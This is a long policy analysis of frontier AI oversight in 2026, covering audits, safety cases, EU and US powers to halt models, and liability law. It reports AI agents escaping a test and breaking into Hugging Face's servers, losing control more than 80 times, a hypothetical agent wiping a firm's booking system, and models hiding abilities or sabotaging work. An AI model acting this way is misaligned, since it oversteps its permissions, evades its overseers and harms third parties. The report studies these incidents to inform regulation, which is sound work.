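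The researchers compared AI evaluators with bodies that oversee food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that companies would respond more consistently with formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. An aviation inspector who finds a cracked part, for example, does more than publish a report. The embedded assessors arrived after the period the study covers, so the study can't show whether working inside a company makes a difference. It does suggest looking in their reports for whether the company answered each finding and whether anyone checked the answer.

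### Illinois's annual audits

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. It is the only measure in the United States that makes outside audits compulsory. On the adoption scale, it is enacted but not yet in force.

A yearly audit still falls short of what Bengio and colleagues recommended, which was for auditors to follow each model from the start of its development. A developer that releases a major model every few months could train and release one between two audits. The auditor might later find that the company had cut corners, but by then millions of people could be using the model.

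Audits can nonetheless cover things that a test of a single model can't. A test might show that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but an auditor who returns each year can ask whether the company tested the model when it was supposed to, whether the people who ran the tests could delay a release, and what happened to last year's findings. The Belfer study couldn't answer that last question from public documents.

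January 2028 is also a long way off, given how fast AI is changing. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI will have had more than a year of experience with embedded assessors, which could give Illinois a better idea of what to expect from an auditor. But the state could also end up enforcing a routine that the companies have already outgrown.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The accord, the embedded assessors and the Illinois law all let the company choose who examines it. Critics object that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A nonprofit that takes no fee has a similar reason, because it needs the company's permission to study unreleased models, and that access is valuable to researchers.

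Good evidence on outside testing comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment there. Under the normal system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

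The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that choosing and paying the auditor was the whole problem. AI safety is also harder to recheck than smoke from a chimney. Two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, which makes a lenient auditor harder to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that professional pride will keep auditors honest.

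The usual reply is that outside testers would have no access at all without the companies' consent. This is largely true in the United States. CAISSI can't demand a model, executive order 14409 rules out compulsory clearance, and no state will require an outside audit before 2028. It is plainly better for METR to work inside Anthropic by invitation than for no outside tester to work there. Companies have also picked some organisations with a reputation to lose. METR would be of little use to Anthropic, or to anyone else, if people stopped believing its reports.

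But the reply is an argument for starting with voluntary access. It doesn't establish that companies should keep choosing their own examiners once a law requires the examination. Industry can pay for oversight without controlling it. American banks pay fees that fund a federal supervisor, but they don't choose its examiners. New York's new AI office will likewise recover its running costs from the developers it oversees. A state could assign auditors from an approved list, or let companies choose their auditors and recheck a sample of the work.

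The Federation of American Scientists has proposed something similar for the NSA's classified tests. Federally funded research centres, whose contracts restrict work for outside clients, would assess the models, and government agencies would still make the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but the centres already have secure facilities and staff who know the subject.

The argument that companies might refuse is already much weaker in the EU, because the Commission's enforcement powers let it choose the examiner itself. But it normally has to wait until the model is on the market.

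## Must developers prove a model safe, and can a government stop one?

An outside auditor's warning changes a release only if the developer has to answer it or a government can act on it. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to make safety cases and governments to have the power to license or halt the most dangerous systems. By December 2026, the EU could make a company withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, though it had not publicly used that power. Britain had no such power, and the US Congress had several bills before it but had passed none.

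### A safety case in miniature

If a developer wants to release a model that knows a lot of biology, the main claim of its safety case might be that the model gives untrained people no significant help in making a dangerous virus. The developer has to back up each step of the argument and state what would prove it wrong.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices do no better with the model than with a search engine | A trial in which two groups attempt the same harmless laboratory task | The group with the model succeeds clearly more often |
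| The model isn't hiding its ability | Testers fine-tune it until it stops refusing, then repeat the tests | The retrained model does much better |
| Release won't make it more dangerous | The developer monitors use and reviews the case before adding new tools | A new tool raises the model's scores |

If five of 50 people in the trial succeed with a search engine and six of 50 succeed with the model, the difference is 2 percentage points. With groups this small, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so the model could still be raising a novice's chance of success from 10% to 24%.

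The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. If a regulator has to prove danger before it can step in, this trial gives it no grounds to act, and the model goes on sale. If the developer has to prove safety, the same trial isn't enough, and the developer could run a bigger one (about 280 people in each group would cut the margin to five points), add safeguards, or wait. Requiring developers to prove safety also gives them a reason to pay for better tests, because uncertainty then delays their products.

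Safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the exercise as paperwork. An AI company writing about its own model shortly before a launch would face a similar temptation. To guard against this, the 2024 paper proposed that governments set the risk thresholds and outside experts assess the cases.

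### Who writes safety cases now

AISI did much of the early research. In November 2024 its researchers and their colleagues published a template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks. That argument fails once a model gains the ability, so in January 2025 a second group, with Tomek Korbak as lead author, sketched one in which the developer shows that it would catch and contain a model that tried to misbehave. Both were worked examples that developers could adapt or ignore.

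In October 2025, Anthropic published something close to a safety case, arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work and contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the argument and broadly agreed. Google DeepMind has promised to review a safety case before releasing a model that reaches certain levels of ability, but the company itself decides whether the case is good enough.

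Signatories of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a model report explaining in detail why a model's risks are acceptable, how much safety margin remains, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold (the right-hand column of the table above). The report is the nearest thing to a safety case in any Western regulatory system. Unlike in the scientists' version, however, the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. Europe has therefore partly adopted the demand for safety cases, and adoption elsewhere has been voluntary.

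### No government has set a number

Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. British safety regulators say an industrial site should expose its neighbours to a yearly risk of death of no more than 1 in 10,000. No government has published a comparable limit for frontier AI.

AI laws use numbers for purposes other than capping the probability of a catastrophe. Compute thresholds determine which developers have duties. California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage defines how severe a catastrophe must be, but a company could comply with the law while believing that its model had a 5% chance of causing one. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit, in February 2025, produced none.

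The NSA's classified hacking test does contain a testable threshold, but it is secret, and crossing it doesn't stop a model's release.

Some legislators have tried setting standards in words rather than numbers. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but legislators removed the ban when they rewrote the act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) defined acceptable risk mitigation by reference to a model's anticipated benefits. Drug regulators also weigh benefits, but they ask for trial results. Unless somebody specifies how to count anticipated benefits, a developer that expects its next model to cure cancer could justify almost any risk.

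### What the EU can order

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. If the developer offers to address the risk first, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

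By early December, four months after these powers took effect, the Commission had not announced any order to restrict or withdraw a model. That is too soon to tell whether it is reluctant to act, and it would probably ask for documents and hold talks long before issuing such an order.

The powers apply to the European market. The Commission can't require a licence for a training run or tell a company in San Francisco to stop one, and a developer that withdrew its model from Europe could keep selling it elsewhere and using it internally. The EU's power to halt deployment is binding and in force, but the EU has taken no action on licensing or halting development.

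### Does Washington already approve releases?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remarked in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a 4 December comparison of new bills, that a licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If this were right, the United States would already have adopted one of the scientists' strongest demands without passing a law.

On paper, executive order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing. Two members of Congress who wanted legislation described the order's review of models as voluntary in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

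The better evidence for the claim comes from 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* corrects the common account that Commerce itself shut the models down. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models came back the next day.

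The government took two leading models away from every customer for more than two weeks, and it acted faster than most licensing authorities could have. But the models were already public, so the episode shows a power to intervene after release. A company that saw this happen to a rival may well ask officials for approval before a launch. The administration keeps its testing framework secret, and officials could be giving informal approvals without the public knowing. The public record supports a narrower description than Hashim and colleagues give, in which developers offer previews voluntarily but under a government threat whose limits nobody has published.

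### Two bills that one senator could block

On 16 September 2026, Republican Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul thought the requirement could extend to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

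A careful definition could meet Paul's worry, for example by covering only the most powerful models. Kennedy's bill would still fall short of the scientists' recommendation, because the developer would control the switch and the government would gain no power to halt anything. A switch would also do little about a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers.

Two weeks later Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried the same shortcut with his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Neither failure shows how a majority of senators would have voted.

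Warner had introduced a tougher bill in July. It would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release, and would fine companies that didn't comply at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A year earlier, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory Energy Department testing of models above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They were still pressing for a vote in September 2026, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

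Cruz was also negotiating his own bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described a draft that would let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. On the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

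Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a kill-switch bill in the House in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Unlike Kennedy's bill, it would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to act against a system that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Tom's Hardware noted that the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so a repeat of that escape apparently wouldn't trigger the new emergency power.

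### Four ways to test and stop a model

The most detailed proposals came at the end of the year, beginning with Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October. Three Democratic-led bills followed: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan; the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December; and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

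| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a model, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing the approval that every advanced model would need |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, if the model is dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards |
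| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | The government, if it shows a court that a catastrophe is imminent |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the 2024 paper recommended. Evaluators would test models both before the company used them internally and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework", which fairly summarizes the purpose of a safety case. The draft also includes liability rules for harm that a developer's models do to third parties.

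Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's duties would begin only 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, evaluators might not arrive until September 2028.

The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte wrote in July has a faster timetable. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing of the outside organisations that check them. Schiff's system would have the government license the models instead. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill.

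Anthropic's draft sets the strictest conditions for stopping a model. The government could act only against a foreseeable and *imminent* risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.

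The word "imminent" could delay government action against a dangerous model. If evaluators found that a model could guide a novice through a year's work to make a dangerous virus, the danger would be serious and foreseeable, but a judge might not call it imminent. By the time it was, thousands of people could have used the model. The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety case puts it on the developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The June export controls support his argument, since Commerce imposed them without first proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

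One argument for a high bar is that it would stop an administration from taking away a company's main product over a political quarrel. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, after the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. The standard for blocking a model could therefore survive the revision.

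None of the three newer bills would override stronger state laws, so they avoid an objection that Bullock (2026) raised in *Congress Should Do Something* to the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded FRONTIER. He considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

All the bills before this Congress will lapse when it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need either President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to override his veto. On the adoption scale, all these measures are proposed only.

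### Automatic triggers, autonomy and security

No government has adopted the rules the scientists wanted, under which duties would automatically become stricter at each capability milestone. The EU's duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which in practice usually means models above its compute threshold, and they don't automatically become stricter as models improve beyond it. Warner's July bill would define a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, or by what someone could modify it to do (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). This definition is based on capability, but officials would still have to judge when a model met it.

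The SAFE AI Act goes further by letting regulators limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The power would be discretionary, so a regulator who was too cautious or too friendly with the industry could leave it unused. Representative George Whitesides has proposed a much milder response to the same danger, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to his office, it would have the Commerce Department's testing centre track how far AI systems carry out AI research themselves. A legislature would need this information to write an automatic trigger, but the bill itself wouldn't slow anything down.

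Governments have done little to restrict AI's autonomy in important roles. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight cover only particular high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement, and neither side can verify that the other is following it.

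Governments have also only partly adopted recommendations for security against state hackers. The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful models. Signatories to the Code of Practice must plan for insiders, non-state hackers and any other attackers they expect. California makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights. A company could meet all these requirements with defences that a determined intelligence service would get through. This weakens every other power in this section, because an order to withdraw a model has no effect on a foreign government that has already copied it.

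### Should governments license frontier models?

Supporters of licensing point out that a model's weights can't be recalled like a faulty car once people have downloaded them, and neither can a pathogen once it is spreading. They therefore think models must be checked before release, as new medicines and airliners are. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding government-set standards and compulsory independent evaluation, arguing that the summer's incidents had shown that companies couldn't be trusted to write their own rules. They did not specifically ask for licences, but licensing is one way to enforce such standards.

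Licensing might even suit developers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network supported the House kill-switch bill by saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", as quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. He meant that customers will trust AI with more important work if someone can stop it. A company might also reasonably prefer a published licensing standard to the sudden export controls of June 2026.

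The most difficult objection is that nobody knows how to test whether a model is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, found that the blueprint's most important requirements depended on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, made a similar point and concluded that the government should license private verifiers, who would compete to develop the missing science. Without good tests, a licensing office could approve any model submitted with enough paperwork, or refuse models on a hunch.

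Whether this counts against licensing depends on who should bear the burden when nobody knows whether a system is safe. Bengio and colleagues would put it on the developer, who would have to wait until an exceptionally dangerous system could be shown to be safe. That is persuasive for a system that might kill millions of people, but much less so for one that might help a competent hacker work somewhat faster, because delay also harms people, including those who would have benefited from medical research or security fixes the model could have produced.

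An administration could also abuse a licensing power by holding up a company whose politics it disliked, and the testers who advise it may answer to the White House. Large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than start-ups, so licences could protect incumbents. Courts, published criteria and a high threshold for coverage would reduce these dangers. The 2024 paper reserved licensing for "exceptionally capable" future systems but did not define the term, so people who accept the principle can still disagree about whether 2026 models already qualify.

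The scientists also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of models, which Schiff's proposed pre-release approval would not cover. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, before release approval would have come up.

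## Who is liable when a frontier model causes serious harm?

A licensing office would try to stop a dangerous model before it did any damage, while liability makes somebody pay afterwards. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful even if no official tells it how. By December 2026, neither American nor EU law had a liability rule written for catastrophes caused by frontier models. Victims had to rely on general rules about negligence and faulty products, and the first lawsuits over escaped AI agents had just begun.

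Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to hold frontier developers and owners accountable for harms that "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented", including those that foreseeably follow from deploying powerful systems whose behaviour the developer can't predict. A company that knows its agent sometimes acts recklessly therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying that nobody could have predicted the specific act. The researchers also wanted governments to hold developers liable if claims in their safety cases later proved false.

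### One break-in and three legal theories

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to find cheap freight, and the agent breaks into a haulage firm's booking system and wipes it. The firm, which has never dealt with the agent's developer, spends $400,000 on repairs and loses $1.5 million in orders. It could sue the developer in three ways.

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. A traditional American test compares the cost of a precaution with the damage it would probably have prevented. If better monitoring would have cost $1 million a year and prevented two break-ins of this size, or $3.8 million in damage, leaving it out looks careless. The haulier would also have to show that the developer could have foreseen the danger. Courts generally require only that the *type* of harm was foreseeable, so records of the agent breaking into other systems during tests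 would help a great deal, and the claim might fail without them.

Under **strict liability**, the haulier would have to prove only that the agent caused the damage, however careful the developer had been. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A judge would have to decide that running an AI agent is one of them.

**Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. To prove that a design is defective, an American claimant often has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, such as an agent that asks permission before using a password it has found. The developer might argue that software is a service, not a product, and American courts have reached different conclusions on this.

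The $1.5 million in lost orders would be hard to recover under all three theories, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses when the victim has no contract with the defendant. It is also debatable whether wiped data counts as damaged property. The haulier could therefore win its case and still bear most of the cost.

The scientists' standard is closest to negligence. They did not ask for strict liability, so a bill that holds even careful developers liable goes further than the 2024 paper.

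### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and could not have released a model that posed such a risk. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from weapons such as a virus, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting largely by itself, or comparably grave harm.

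Only the state, not the victims, could have sued over a breach of these safety duties. If a breach caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later breaches. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $50 million for the first breach and $150 million for later ones.

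An early version of California's SB 1047 required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI objected that this would encourage companies to focus on what the attorney general could prove rather than on making their systems safe, and recommended strict liability instead. In August 2024, legislators moved further from strict liability by adopting "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.

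Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would hurt academic and open-source work by making developers liable for what other people did with modified copies of their models.

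Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to liability itself, and he said that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

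SB 53, the disclosure law he signed a year later, imposes no duty of reasonable care and doesn't ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models. But it doesn't prevent victims from suing for negligence, and a company's published framework may help them because the framework records which dangers the company foresaw and which precautions it considered sensible.

Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, has attracted less attention but is closer to this recommendation. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. The 2024 paper recommended that regulators "clarify legal responsibilities arising from existing liability frameworks", and the law does so on one important point, which makes it a partial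 adoption.

### Europe dropped one directive and kept the other

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove negligence. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had shown fault, judges could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did. The directive would have covered any losses that national law already recognised, including purely financial ones in some countries. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

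The revised Product Liability Directive survived, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers only products that reach the market after that date. It settles that software is a product and treats the maker of an AI system as a manufacturer. A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

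The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and countries can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability, as the old rules allowed. A developer whose defective model helped cause thousands of deaths could in principle owe compensation for all of them. But the directive is very weak on economic losses. Only individuals can claim, and it excludes purely economic loss and damage to property used solely for business. The haulier would get nothing, and neither would a bank or the businesses that lost a month's trade because a model had shut down the electricity grid.

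A developer can also avoid liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Testers often find frontier models' dangerous abilities late, so companies would have good reason to use it. The directive also does not cover a model that escapes during testing, because its developer has not yet put it on the market. On the adoption scale, the directive is rated as enacted but not yet in force, and as a partial match.

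### Bills to create liability, and bills to limit it

Several American politicians would also treat AI as a product. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in the Senate in September 2025. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car whose maker a parent can sue. The bill's text on congress.wiki uses the alternative-design test, but a claimant could skip the test if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A later Senate draft contains the same exception and expressly covers financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

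The OpenAI incidents of 2026 drew attention to people harmed by a product they had never used. In October, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, the bipartisan House draft, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues called this an "ambitious liability regime". As they describe it, a developer couldn't escape liability by showing that it never meant its model to break in anywhere, so the haulier would be in a much better position than today. The rule could also go beyond the scientists' standard if it applied to actions that no developer could have foreseen.

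The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a bill for states to copy that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified copies. Contracts that pass a developer's liability on to its customers would be void, and victims would have six years from discovering their injury to sue. The institute's alternative is a product liability bill that lists what makes a model defective, including poor testing before release and a lack of human control.

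Other legislators want to reduce liability for developers who meet certain conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that a government offers in return for outside audits and openness. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would override state liability law to protect developers from lawsuits when licensed professionals use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its training data sources, test results and known failures, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a new flaw, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Developers who acted recklessly would lose this protection. A doctor who relied on a bad AI treatment plan would still be liable to the patient.

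Lummis's bill would remove developers' liability in return for disclosure alone. This has some merit, because a company afraid of lawsuits may avoid writing down what it knows about its own model. But a developer could describe a danger accurately without reducing it.

| Law or proposal | Could the haulier sue the developer under it? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California negligence law with AB 316 | Yes, but it must prove carelessness and may not recover lost orders | In force |
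| SB 1047 | No; only the state could have sued over safety breaches | Vetoed |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, because it is a business | Applies to products marketed after 9 December |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, if it proves a defect | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Apparently yes, for an unintended action | Draft |
| Model strict liability bill | No; $1.9 million is not a catastrophe | Model text |

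### The first lawsuits

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim over OpenAI's escaped agents, but it had not sued by the end of September 2026. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco instead. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the nonprofit's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and cites AB 316 to preempt the defence that the agents acted by themselves.

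The nonprofit is suing over its own injury and wants court orders rather than damages, although Duball called the suit a class action. It says its staff lost dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss that can entitle an organisation to sue over unfair business practices. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

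On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a much bigger case against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. He argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company knew its models "do not behave predictably", and that the attack was nevertheless "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed safeguards and tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. This is almost exactly the scientists' point about unpredictable systems. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled people about how closely it watched its experiments, which resembles the scientists' demand for liability over false safety claims. He says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that it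 had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found. He pointed to the company's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. Similar failures elsewhere could help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's normal standard, but they would also make it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

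The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement to each user could make the total far larger. Bonta also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and end the nuisance, which could cost it much more than the fines. In an earlier California nuisance case, paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards removing lead paint from homes.

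Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, began as a consumer protection case. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed it in June, accusing the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked that court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He argued that the company's leaders had themselves endorsed such limits, writing in the motion, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). There was no sign of a ruling by early December. If Uthmeier won, a county judge in Florida would halt the development of frontier models,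 which no federal agency clearly has the power to do.

Hacking law may be of limited use in holding developers liable. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, asked whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers a company whose agent broke into a system without instructions. The act generally requires intentional access, and a developer can say it intended none. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar difficulty. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, saw a possible gap where a company negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system without meaning any harm.

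Duball reported that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that more autonomous models could do more damage when they make errors or pursue the wrong goals. Securities law obliges companies to list such risks, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to lose in court, but it does show that the company can't tell which laws apply.

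### Harm larger than the company

Liability works badly when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. For example, a developer worth $50 billion with a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster creates an expected harm of $500 million a year. Because the company can lose only what it has, its own expected loss is $50 million. A safety measure that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would save society $250 million a year but the company only $25 million, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the company's saving would fall to $12.5 million.

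People who study AI consider losses on that scale plausible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was above 10% if governments and companies took no extra precautions. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts also thought that users and the public were the most exposed, and that developers and governments were the most responsible for acting.

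The other great difficulty is proof. If someone designed a virus with a model's help and it started a pandemic, investigators might never find that person, let alone the chat logs. Even if they did, the developer could argue that a textbook would have been just as useful. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and a bereaved family would have more trouble getting evidence than a state attorney general. The family would have to show that the model caused the harm even under strict liability.

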